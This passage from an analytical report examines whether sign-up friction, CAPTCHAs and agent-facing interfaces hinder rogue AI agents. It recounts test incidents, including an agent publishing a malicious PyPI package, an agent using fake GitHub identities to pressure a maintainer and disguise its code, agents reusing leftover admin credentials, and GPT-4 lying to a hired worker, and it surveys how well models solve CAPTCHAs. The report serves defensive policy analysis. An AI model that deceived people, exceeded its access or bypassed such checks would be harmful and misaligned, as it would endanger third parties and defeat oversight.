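The Mythos 5 run offers the best evidence on friction, because sign-up requirements delayed the agent for much of the session. The agent planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and wait for its practice target to install it. Publishing required a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. The agent looked for a free number, then for money to buy one, and got neither. It then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number and that PyPI accepted.

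The agent settled on this plan by about its 70th action and published the package at around its 1,400th, out of 1,881. If it worked at a steady pace, the gap was at least about seven hours, based on the shortest run time that Anthropic reports. A person monitoring the agent would have had ample time to intervene, and the more than 200 actions it spent on email providers would have been hard to miss. But nobody was watching, so the delay didn't stop the agent from publishing the package.

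The agent never obtained a phone number, so it might have failed if every email provider that PyPI accepted had required one. PyPI's sign-up process was only as strict as the most lenient of those providers. A phone requirement would also have turned away people who have no phone or don't want to give out their number.

PyPI's security systems removed the package within about an hour. If the repository had held new packages back for a few hours, ordinary users would have been safe, but the company whose database the agent entered might not have been. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies checking new software, and a waiting period is meant to allow time for such checks.

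Obstacles can also show an agent that it has reached a real service. The Mythos 5 agent wrote in its reasoning that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation and carried on. When Anthropic's researchers replayed this moment and questioned the model, it said it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine.

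That answer is weak evidence that a passport check would have worked. The model's replies varied with the wording of the question, and stronger hints that the internet was real did not change what it did. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers added a line saying outright that the server was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays. These experiments also changed Anthropic's view of the incidents. In July the company had called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, but by September it also blamed recklessness and biased reasoning in the models.

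### Invented identities on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also ran the replication tests, deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol.

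In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code. AISI confirms that the agent created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). AISI ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July and has found no resulting harm. Willison thought the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters.

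Unlike the Hugging Face case, this one involved ordinary sign-up barriers, which failed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent registered with six providers of network services and passed four CAPTCHAs in the process. OpenAI (2026) confirms that the agent opened accounts with outside providers and says it also tried to get around request limits. iTnews doesn't report how many CAPTCHAs the agent failed, so its success rate is unknown.

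GitHub's restrictions still helped expose the agent, although GitHub could not have planned this. The agent got around some of them in a way that produced unusual network traffic, which set off AISI's alarm. An obstacle that an agent can overcome may therefore still expose it if its operator is monitoring it.

Human review kept the malicious code out of the project. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on people being alert and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. The agent's plan also relied on a second account that posed as an independent reviewer. A rule of one account per real person would have made that account much harder to create, but would not have stopped the agent from submitting the code.

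### Meta, Google and a shared test environment

Less is public about the other two companies, Meta and Google. Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw at another company (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model also changed that company's internal systems, according to an unnamed person cited by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. Meta would not give NPR (2026) any more detail. Google confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May (Willison, 2026). It is unclear how long either developer's agents ran, who stopped them or whether they faced any sign-up check or limit, so there is no basis for judging whether friction would have helped.

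Irregular ran the tests in both cases. It also built the environment in which another OpenAI model broke into a real website, and it reported that incident to OpenAI on 29 July. As in the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real site. So many of the year's incidents came from this one company's tests that they can't count as independent evidence of how often agents escape.

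Even less is known about how often this happens in ordinary use. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe as its four. That is reassuring, but the search relied on Claude to review the transcripts that an initial scan had flagged.

### Access that outlasts the agent

None of these agents had to pay for its own computing, since developers or testers provided the computers they all ran on. The Mythos 5 agent could not raise enough money for a phone number. Anthropic states that in its first three incidents Claude did not copy itself elsewhere or deliberately try to escape. OpenAI and AISI likewise attribute their agents' behaviour to the tasks they had set. The incidents show that agents can reach public services and open accounts there, but they provide little evidence that agents can already sustain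 themselves independently.

Some of what the agents built outlasted them. In July OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created inside the company's network. On 19 July agents running a different model in a separate test had found key material left over from earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. At AISI, one agent left its GitHub account and written instructions where later agents found and used them.

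This resembles part of the third level that Qu and colleagues describe, where copies of an agent inherit its keys and memory, but here people started each new run. Even so, if an operator shuts down an agent without cancelling its accounts, the next agent may be able to use them.

### OpenClaw on other people's computers

One case outside the laboratories occurred in February 2026, when an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version of Cline, a coding assistant, on npm, a public repository for JavaScript software. The altered version also installed OpenClaw without asking the user. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on its user's own computer and can work with files, websites and messaging accounts. The altered version was available for about eight hours before Cline's developers replaced it.

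OpenClaw did not spread itself, and the unwanted installation did more harm than anything the copies did afterwards. A CAPTCHA or an identity check on new accounts would not have helped, because the attacker was publishing as an established project. Asking a maintainer to confirm each release in person would plausibly have stopped the attack, but many projects automate their releases to avoid that step.

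## Do interfaces built for agents help rogue ones?

The agents in the 2026 incidents mostly had to deal with sign-up pages and services designed for people. Companies are now adding interfaces designed for agents, which make many of the same steps quicker and easier. How much this helps a rogue agent depends on whether an interface only saves effort or also removes a check the agent would otherwise have to pass.

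### From finding a site to paying it

The simplest interfaces help an agent read a website. A site puts its llms.txt file at the root of its domain, where an agent can find it without searching. The file gives the site's name and a short description, then lists the important pages with a line about each, so the agent can go straight to the one it needs. Some sites will also send any page as plain text, without the code that controls its layout. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, report that this cut the number of tokens by up to 80 percent. Model providers charge for each token, so shorter pages are cheaper to read.

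An API lets an agent act as well as read. The Decoder's *Microsoft finds API agents are faster but GUI agents more flexible* gives the example of a calendar, where an agent can create an appointment with one function call or open the app, find the right screen and fill in the form. Ordinarily a programmer has to connect the agent to each API separately, but MCP makes this unnecessary. The agent connects to an MCP server and requests a list of its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The model then chooses a tool and receives the result of the call.

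WebMCP does something similar inside the browser. A web page registers functions such as "add to basket", and an agent working in that browser calls them instead of looking for the right button. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) explains that the functions run inside the page and reuse the user's existing login. Engineers from Google and Microsoft published a draft of the standard in February 2026, and Chrome is running a public trial.

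Temporary accounts let an agent start using a service before anyone has signed up. Cloudflare introduced them on 19 June 2026, with the 60-minute limit and computing puzzle described earlier. When an agent tries to publish without a login, Cloudflare's command-line tool prints a message explaining how to continue with a temporary account. Chatterjee and colleagues added the message so that agents could learn about the option without a human telling them.

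The last step is payment, which x402 lets an agent make without filling in a card form. The agent requests something from a server, and the server replies that payment is required and states the price and terms. The agent then pays and repeats the request. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists x402 alongside AP2, Google's payment protocol for agents. AP2 relies on a signed record of what a user has authorised the agent to buy, so it needs a user, but an agent can pay through x402 with only a funded wallet.

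Few websites offer interfaces for agents yet. Jesus and Morrison scanned the 200,000 most visited domains in 2026, leaving out types of site that agents have no reason to visit. Only 3.9 percent would send a page as plain text on request. Fewer than 15 sites published either a description of an MCP server or a catalogue of their APIs in the standard place. MCP servers are much more common than this, but most are not part of a popular website. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a scan in May that found more than 21,000 on the public internet.

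The llms.txt file has the opposite problem, since many sites publish one but few AI systems seem to look for it. Search Engine Journal's *The Agentic Web Is Splitting Into Two Bets* reports that a plugin on more than three million WordPress sites creates the file by default. In June 2026 John Mueller of Google called it "purely speculative for now" and said no AI system used it. His claim may be too strong, because an agent will read the file if someone points it there, as Jesus and Morrison did in their tests. But agents rarely look for the file unprompted, so it is unlikely to help a rogue one much.

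### The case for withholding them

The argument against these interfaces has four premises:

1. A rogue agent needs to find services, use them, register and pay.
2. Interfaces built for agents make each of these steps cheaper.
3. The saving is more than the agent could achieve through pages made for people.
4. A service that withholds the interface preserves the difference.

The first claim is only partly true. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used leaked credentials and security flaws, so they had little need to register and no need to pay. The claim fits an agent that buys its own computing much better, because that agent has to deal with sellers every day.

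There is good evidence that interfaces built for agents make the steps cheaper. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four imitation online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a graphics card or completing a purchase. Some agents clicked through the web pages, some used MCP, some used NLWeb, which lets an agent put a question to a site in ordinary language, and some searched an index that the researchers had made by copying the shops' pages. The results are averages over four models from 2025, and a task counts as complete only if the answer was exactly right.

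| Route | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Index of copied pages | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

MCP roughly halved the cost and cut the time by almost four fifths. Such savings could decide whether an agent that has to cover its own costs can keep running. With GPT-5-mini, a cheap model, Steiner and colleagues measured an average cost of 8 cents a task through web pages and 3 cents through MCP. At a hundred tasks a day, MCP would save $5, nearly the whole daily profit of the agent in the earlier break-even example.

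Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* found a far larger gap. It compared two agents running the same Claude model. One operated a shop's administration panel through screenshots and clicks, and the other called the same functions through an API. The screenshot agent took about 17 minutes and 551,000 input tokens, while the API agent took 20 seconds and 12,000 tokens. On its first attempt, the screenshot agent also missed three of four customer reviews because they were further down the page, and it finished only after the testers wrote out 14 steps for it. Reflex sells software that generates APIs, and it tested a single task with three screenshot runs, so the factor of 45 is better read as an example than as an average.

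### Do agents still need an API?

Until recently, agents were so bad at using screens that withholding an API could stop them. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, the first agents succeeded about 12 percent of the time and people about 72 percent. By August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had completed 86 percent of the tasks in a revised version using only the screen.

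Comparisons that hold the model constant also show the gap in success closing. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model the same operations through a screen and through an API. The two scores were within four points on all four kinds of task, and the screen did better on two. These tasks involved moving through simulated buildings and marking objects in video, using software written for the experiment, which was probably easier to operate than a typical website. *GUI vs. CLI* compared the screen with text commands on desktop tasks. The best screen agent passed 59.1 percent and the best command-line agent 48.2 percent, but the latter rose to 69.3 percent after the researchers filled gaps in its set of commands, since a structured interface helps only with the actions its designer included.

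*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful comparison for websites. It tested five models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code repository. In a system called Hybrid-Agent, the models worked first with pages alone and then with the sites' APIs as well. The last column gives the models' results in WALT, a different system for controlling a browser, without any APIs or other tools.

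| Model | Hybrid-Agent, pages only | Hybrid-Agent, pages and APIs | WALT, pages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5% | 49.9% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3% | 38.9% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2% | 42.7% | 44.5% |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6% | 31.2% | 35.3% |

APIs help every model a lot in Hybrid-Agent, but every model did even better in WALT without APIs. The two systems show the model different information about each page, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it is a serious problem for the third premise. Someone who runs an agent could gain as much from better browser software as from a site's API, and the site can't control which browser software an agent uses.

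*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) supports the same conclusion for programming work, though it covers only one task. Two of its seven agent programs had no support for MCP and completed every run in the main set of trials using ordinary command-line tools. When agents had MCP tools, they used them exclusively in only six of 21 runs.

The third premise is therefore weak as a claim about whether agents succeed, and stronger as a claim about what they spend. A capable agent can now do most things through a web page, but each screenshot it has to examine costs money. That matters for an agent that must cover its expenses from its own earnings, but not for one running on a developer's computers, as all the agents in the laboratory incidents were.

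### Cheap models and expensive ones

If APIs helped weak models most, an agent could use a cheaper model and would need less income to keep running. Lou and colleagues' figures give this some support. APIs more than doubled the success rate of GPT-5-nano, the weakest of the five models, and raised GPT-5's by a little over a third. In percentage points, however, the two gained about the same, and GPT-5-mini gained most.

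Access to tools can also make a weak model perform worse. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of one small model on 309 desktop tasks, first with the screen alone and then with MCP tools added. The version that reasons before acting improved from 30.5 to 34.5 percent, but the one that doesn't reason first fell from 25.4 to 19.5 percent. It ignored useful tools, got their names wrong or reported unfinished tasks as done. Even the better version used a tool on only 55 of the tasks, although a suitable one existed for 230.

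The shopping experiment's results are also mixed. On tasks that involved filling a basket or checking out, GPT-5-mini completed 53 percent through web pages and 67 percent through MCP, but at a higher cost through MCP. GPT-4.1, an older model, completed all of these tasks through web pages but only 73 percent through MCP. In Reflex's test, the cheaper Claude Haiku finished the job through the API in under eight seconds but couldn't finish it through the screen. Reflex attributes that failure to the output format its browser software required, so it is not good evidence that small models can't use screens.

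A well-made API can bring some tasks within reach of a cheap model, but weak models do not always benefit more than strong ones. The effect is also temporary, because each year's cheap models can do what expensive models could do only a short time earlier.

### What happens when a service withholds an interface

If a site offers no API, someone else may build one. WALT can explore a website and turn common sequences of clicks into functions that any model can call. Lou and colleagues report that functions built by GPT-5-mini raised GPT-5-nano's success rate on WebArena from 24.4 to 28.6 percent. Mistral Large 3.1 gained slightly more, but the two strongest models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, gained nothing. An operator could therefore use a more expensive model once to study a site, then a cheap one to use it every day. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) describes a way to generate interfaces for agents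 from software made for people, with a check on each operation. These interfaces can run as command-line tools or over MCP.

The cheapest route in the shopping experiment supports the same point. Its search index was built from the shops' ordinary pages, so the agents needed no special interface from the shops to find products. To buy anything, they did need functions that the researchers supplied. A shop that refused to offer MCP would have hindered these agents' searches very little.

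Withholding an agent interface hinders rogue agents much more when the interface would remove a requirement, such as a login, an email address or a payment card. An agent can reformat a page for itself, but only the service can waive its requirements. An email service that gave agents an address on request would have removed an obstacle that delayed the agent in the PyPI incident, whereas an llms.txt file would hardly have helped it.

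Refusing an agent a proper way in can also backfire. Jesus and Morrison note that when a site has no way to grant an agent access, some people let it use a browser in which they are already logged in. The agent then has all of its user's permissions, and the site may be unable to tell the agent from the user.

### Does a structured interface give the service more control?

Supporters of agent interfaces argue that a service can best impose conditions on agents through them. Services usually do this with OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. The agent sends its user to the service's own login page, where the user approves particular permissions. The service then gives the agent a token that covers only those permissions, and the service can cancel it later. A bank could let an agent read transactions but not make transfers. The bank's log would also list which function each agent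 called, which is easier to interpret than a series of clicks.

OAuth also makes some detection unnecessary. A service doesn't need to analyse mouse movements if every request carries a token it issued to a known account.

Services may not use these controls. The first version of MCP, in November 2024, had no authentication requirement for servers on the internet because its designers had local tools in mind. Since March 2025, its rules have prescribed OAuth for authentication over the web, but they still allow a server to accept anyone. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers and tested what authentication they required.

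| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

So about three fifths of the servers required some kind of authentication. A fixed key is cruder than OAuth because it works like a password and gives the service no standard way to ask a user for consent. Padilla reports that 91.8 percent of the 414 servers he tested in July 2026 lacked OAuth, but that figure includes servers protected by keys, so the share open to everyone was smaller.

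Zhou and colleagues also found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could fully test. The most common flaws involved a feature that lets new agent software register itself automatically. The feature exists because a service can't approve every such program by hand, but it also means that a program's registration reveals little about who is behind it.

The open servers they sampled were mostly tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, though one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. More worryingly, the 640 servers Padilla confirmed had 687 tools that could run system commands without any access control. An ownerless agent normally has to pay for a computer, but a server that runs strangers' commands gives it one for free. The agent may not be able to stay there long, since 41.6 percent of the servers in one of Padilla's surveys were gone three days later.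 That turnover also makes it harder to find whoever is responsible for a badly protected server.

The supporters are right about what a careful operator can do with a structured interface, but using MCP doesn't ensure that operators take that care. The sensible response to an open server is to require a login, since going back to web pages would just replace one unprotected interface with another.

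### Files that state the rules

Some files for agents set limits as well as permitting access. The oldest is robots.txt, which sites have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which parts to leave alone. Jesus and Morrison found one on 78 percent of the sites they scanned, and nearly all were written for search engines. A site can use robots.txt to forbid an agent to fetch a page, but not to let the agent browse a shop while forbidding it to buy.

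Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json to fill that gap. It can specify whether an agent may click a particular button, how often, and whether a person must confirm first. For example, a forum could allow agents ten posts an hour and require the names of any accounts they create to end in "bot". The file can also direct agents to the site's preferred API.

*AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026) takes the opposite approach and lists what agents may do. An entry gives the address of a function, the login it needs and the number of requests allowed per minute. The document is one person's proposal to the body that maintains internet standards, and it expires on 14 December 2026 unless someone renews it.

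No such file can block an agent's actions. Cardillo's draft states that the file is "not a trust boundary" and that servers must enforce every limit themselves. In the draft's own example, an imaginary shop lets agents that call themselves "claude" make more requests, but any program can use that name.

Marro and colleagues accept this limitation. They note that the big search engines have generally obeyed robots.txt, while scrapers that want as much data as possible often ignore it. They hope most agents would follow rules they could read, so that sites could concentrate on blocking the rest. Anthropic's banner experiment gives this hope some support. A published rule may also restrain a runaway agent whose operator never meant it to cause trouble, though it won't stop an agent that pursues its goal regardless. It also means an operator can't credibly claim that the site's wishes were unclear.

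### Where friction belongs

The interfaces differ enough that a single policy for all of them would be a mistake.

| Interface | What an agent can do without it | Reasonable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| llms.txt and plain-text pages | Read the ordinary pages at greater cost | The same limits as for ordinary pages |
| API and MCP tools that read public data | Read the pages or search a copy of them | A limit on volume |
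| API, MCP and WebMCP tools that change something | Click through the site, if it can log in | A login with narrow permissions that the service can cancel |
| Temporary accounts | Sign up like a person, or find a laxer provider | Small allowances, early expiry and a person to take over |
| x402 and AP2 | Pay by card, if it has one | Stricter the more useful the purchase is for staying online |

There is little safety reason to make public information harder for agents to read. Doing so makes extra work for every agent, and an interface built for agents gives a rogue one nothing it couldn't get from the web page. A publisher may still have good commercial reasons not to offer one.

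Creating accounts and publishing deserve more caution, and for these the details of an interface's design matter more than whether it was built for agents. Cloudflare's temporary accounts replace the login with other limits. According to Cloudflare, an account can hold up to 1,000 website files and one small database, and its token permits fewer operations than a permanent account's. None of the products it lists is a server capable of running a large language model, so an agent could put up a website there but could not run its own model. The main weakness is that an agent can request another account when the first expires after an hour. The limit on new accounts therefore has to hold across repeated requests from the same source, or the agent can extend its hosting for as long as it keeps requesting accounts. Even a single hour is long enough for a fraudulent page to deceive someone.

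With payments, what the agent buys matters more than the protocol. A rogue agent can use a month's server rental to survive, but not a recipe bought for a fraction of a cent. A seller that accepts x402 for server rental without asking who the customer is removes one of the few points where somebody might notice that the agent has no owner. Galilee and colleagues say that every paid interaction leaves a receipt, which would help an investigator trace spending, but the receipt identifies only the wallet unless someone has tied that wallet to a person.

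## Can CAPTCHAs still keep agents out?

An agent without an interface of its own has to use the same pages as people, where the best-known obstacle is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"). Services put CAPTCHAs in front of actions that programs could abuse in bulk, such as opening accounts or submitting forms.

### From puzzles to background scores

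Computer scientists set out the principle behind CAPTCHAs in 2003. A server generates a puzzle with a known answer, such as a distorted word, and admits any visitor who solves it. The test works only while people find that kind of puzzle easy and programs can't solve it, so it becomes less effective as AI improves.

Designers have therefore had to keep changing the puzzle. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, describe how grids of photographs replaced distorted text once programs could read it. Game-like puzzles about rotating or matching objects then replaced the grids. By early 2026, leading models solved some of these puzzles 80 to 100 percent of the time.

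The big providers had already begun to move away from puzzles. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile score a visitor's behaviour instead. Such a system works in the background. It collects technical details of the browser, runs small checks as the page loads and may record how the visitor moves and clicks. It combines these with what it knows about the network address to estimate how likely the visitor is to be a program. The site can then admit visitors with good scores without showing them a puzzle, and challenge or refuse those with bad scores.

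Unlike a puzzle, which tests an ability, a score measures how much a visitor resembles an ordinary person, and even a well-behaved agent may not. Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting on internet standards, describes agents as "guilty by association" because anti-abuse systems put much of their effort into detecting automation. The slides conclude that agents will need special treatment to succeed.

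### People against programs in 2023

CAPTCHAs were failing well before AI agents became common. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) compared people with programs on the types then in use. People answered correctly 50 to 85 percent of the time, while programs scored 85 to 100 percent, mostly above 96. The programs were also faster on every type except reCAPTCHA's image grids, where both took about 18 seconds. People took 22 seconds when the grids appeared as part of an ordinary task.

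The human figures for distorted text need some care because the study measured accuracy as agreement between participants, which an ambiguous image lowers even if nobody is careless. But no plausible correction would restore the intended gap between humans and bots. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months, concluded that services should stop using it and similar technology.

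### The worker GPT-4 hired

The best-known story about AI and CAPTCHAs also dates from 2023. The evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA and told him it had a vision impairment. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that early news reports presented this as a scheme the model had come up with on its own.

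ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much the researchers arranged for GPT-4. In the prompt, they told it that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted to use a commercial CAPTCHA-solving service, and that its task was to hire a person to open an account there. They supplied a TaskRabbit login, a false name, a phone number, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each page to it in text.

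The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 encountered another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in. It planned to delegate this one to a copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 then asked the worker for help, and he solved one, but a second appeared. He jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. Without being prompted to lie, GPT-4 wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

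GPT-4 never got into the account. The worker solved the second CAPTCHA, but it had expired by the time GPT-4 tried to submit the answer, and the researcher ended the test. The episode is good evidence that a model of that time would deceive someone to finish a task, but it does little to show that the model could plan its way around a barrier. It is also out of date, since current models can look at the pictures themselves and have less need to hire anyone.

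### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Some recent benchmarks use the kinds of puzzle already found on the web. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) has 20 such types, and *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adopted the same types for a much larger set.

Other researchers are trying to restore the gap between people and agents with new puzzles. Liu and colleagues designed 27 types of puzzle that depend on perception, memory and precise movement. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides words, objects and human figures among moving dots, so that the target is hard to make out in any single frame. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) contains 125 tasks about three-dimensional space, such as getting a sofa round the corner of a corridor. *GestaltBench* (2026) includes a small prototype in which the visitor must combine local details into a whole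 image.

| Benchmark | Date | Puzzles | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open CaptchaWorld* | May 2025 | 225 of 20 types | 93.3% | 40.0% (o3) |
| *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* | February 2026 | 519 of 27 types | 98.8% | 5.9% (GPT-5.2) |
| *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* | September 2026 | 600 of 3 types | 99.6% | 16.8% |
| *CaptchaArena* | September 2026 | 4,000 of 20 types | 94.1% | 71.7% (a small model trained for the test) |
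| *TuringSpace* | November 2026 | 125 tasks, three versions of each | 94.1% | 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *GestaltBench* | November 2026 | 16 | 66.1% | 25.0% (two models tied) |

On familiar types, the best score rose from 40 to about 70 percent in 16 months, although the two benchmarks used different puzzles and software. Averages also hide weak puzzle types that a site might unknowingly rely on. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), a small open model trained on each puzzle type solved 98.5 percent of distorted words, compared with 84 percent for people. It also did better than people on three-by-three picture grids (96 percent to 88), but far worse on another kind of character puzzle (32 percent to 92).

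The very low scores on new puzzles are less reassuring than they look because they partly result from how Liu and colleagues selected the puzzles. They kept a puzzle type only if a fast, cheap model solved fewer than 30 percent of a trial batch and people solved more than 90 percent.

Ding and colleagues add that several of those puzzles depend on animation or timed clicks, which an agent can't follow if its software shows it only still screenshots. That is a limit of the software as much as of the model. The moving-dot test, where the best score matched guessing among six options, may have the same problem. But agents did much better on a version without the distracting background, so the camouflage clearly matters too. The models in both tests are older than GPT-6, and the moving-dot paper doesn't claim that machines will always fail.

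*TuringSpace* is the best guide to current models because it sets no time limit and puts every clue on the screen. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1 percent of the puzzles, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3 percent and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9 percent. But the models were less consistent than people. GPT-6 Astra solved all three versions of a task 58.4 percent of the time, compared with 84.8 percent for people.

*GestaltBench* illustrates the other danger, that a CAPTCHA can block people as well as agents. The three models it tested failed its puzzles most of the time, although two of them made no mistakes on one of the four kinds of puzzle. The seven people who tried the puzzles failed a third of the time, so a site that adopted such a test would turn away many customers.

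Sites usually let visitors retry a CAPTCHA because people make mistakes, so even a large gap in scores gives limited protection. A program that guesses at random among six possible answers passes one time in six, which gives it an 84 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A CAPTCHA with six possible answers therefore needs a strict limit on attempts.

Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle seems to work better than checking the answer alone. *HLL* (Song, Su et al., 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 percent on plain pages and 62 percent of the harder versions. For eight of the types, *HLL* also tested the models with a requirement that their clicks and drags be consistent with a genuine solution. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to 24 percent on those types, and the highest score of any model was 45 percent.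 This supports the providers' move towards watching behaviour. The value of such a check to a real site depends on how many people would fail it, and developers could train agents to move more naturally, just as they trained them to answer correctly.

### What a CAPTCHA does to an agent that can pass

A CAPTCHA can still slow down an agent that eventually solves it. Liu and colleagues found that models set to reason at length could take between 16 and 77 minutes on one complex puzzle, while people averaged 31 seconds. Few sites would keep a puzzle open that long. A deadline can stop an agent that would otherwise have got through, as happened when GPT-4's answer expired.

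Each attempt also costs money. Liu and colleagues spent about $3,122 testing GPT-5.2. The model's scores on individual puzzle types are all multiples of 20 percent, which suggests it attempted a smaller set of 135 puzzles, five of each type. If so, each attempt cost about $23 and each success about $390. The ownerless agent in the earlier break-even example, which saves $6 a day, would need more than two months' savings to open one account.

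Liu and colleagues conclude that automated attacks would be "financially ruinous regardless of the compute budget", but their own results contradict this. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50 and solved about 3 percent of them, which works out at less than 50 cents per success. The same ownerless agent could afford that several times a day. An operator who cared about cost would not have used the expensive model.

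Third, CAPTCHAs can help sites detect agents. A site can record how a visitor attempts a puzzle, and repeated failures or an odd way of dragging a piece give it a reason to look more closely. These records can remain useful even after the puzzle becomes easy for agents, provided that someone looks at them.

Delay and cost both shrink as models improve. In *CaptchaArena*, training raised the score of an open model with nine billion parameters from 11.4 to 71.7 percent, slightly above the 69.2 percent of the best of three commercial models. The same kind of model rose from 1.6 to 33.1 percent on *TuringSpace* after training on puzzles from the benchmark's own generators. A CAPTCHA service needs a program that can produce an endless supply of new puzzles with known answers, and anyone who obtains that program or imitates it well can generate as much training material as they want.

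Solving CAPTCHAs doesn't get easier for people as it does for models. People needed 33 seconds on average to solve a *TuringSpace* puzzle, and making puzzles harder to keep up with models is likely to lengthen that time. Each generation of models therefore shifts more of the burden from programs to people, and disabled users bear more of it than most.

A CAPTCHA also protects only the pages it appears on. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* notes that most CAPTCHAs rely on images or sound, so they don't suit an API or MCP server that exchanges text.

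### Agents that decline to try

Many agent products decline to solve CAPTCHAs as a matter of policy, or hand the page to their user. To account for this in their benchmark, Ding and colleagues told the models that solving the puzzles was authorised and prepared a standard reply for Claude models that stopped to ask.

Such policies make CAPTCHAs look more effective than they are, because the agents that obey them pose the least risk to a site. Suppose 100 agents reach a sign-up page, and 90 follow such a policy while the other 10 try to get past the CAPTCHA by any means. If those 10 pass as often as GPT-6 Astra did on *TuringSpace*, about 7 get in. The site has stopped about 93 percent of the agents, but all of those it admitted are willing to ignore its restrictions.

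CAPTCHAs still have some value when they stop a compliant agent and bring its user back to the screen, so they are a reasonable way to interrupt a runaway agent from a mainstream product. They do much less against an agent whose operator has chosen an open model and trained it to solve puzzles. If an agent has no owner, there is no user to bring back.

The policy is also specific to a product and its setting, so it may not hold elsewhere. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol passed CAPTCHAs in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where the usual filters were off. A website can't tell from a visitor's browser which restrictions apply to the model controlling it.

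### Tests that admit agents

Some services now need to admit agents and keep people out. Moltbook is a social network meant for AI agents, and on other sites agents hire one another for small jobs. Xu and colleagues observe that these platforms can't check whether a member is really an agent, so a person could pose as one, gain the others' trust and disrupt their work. Several programmers had already written reversed CAPTCHAs, but most of these required calculations that a ten-line script could do.

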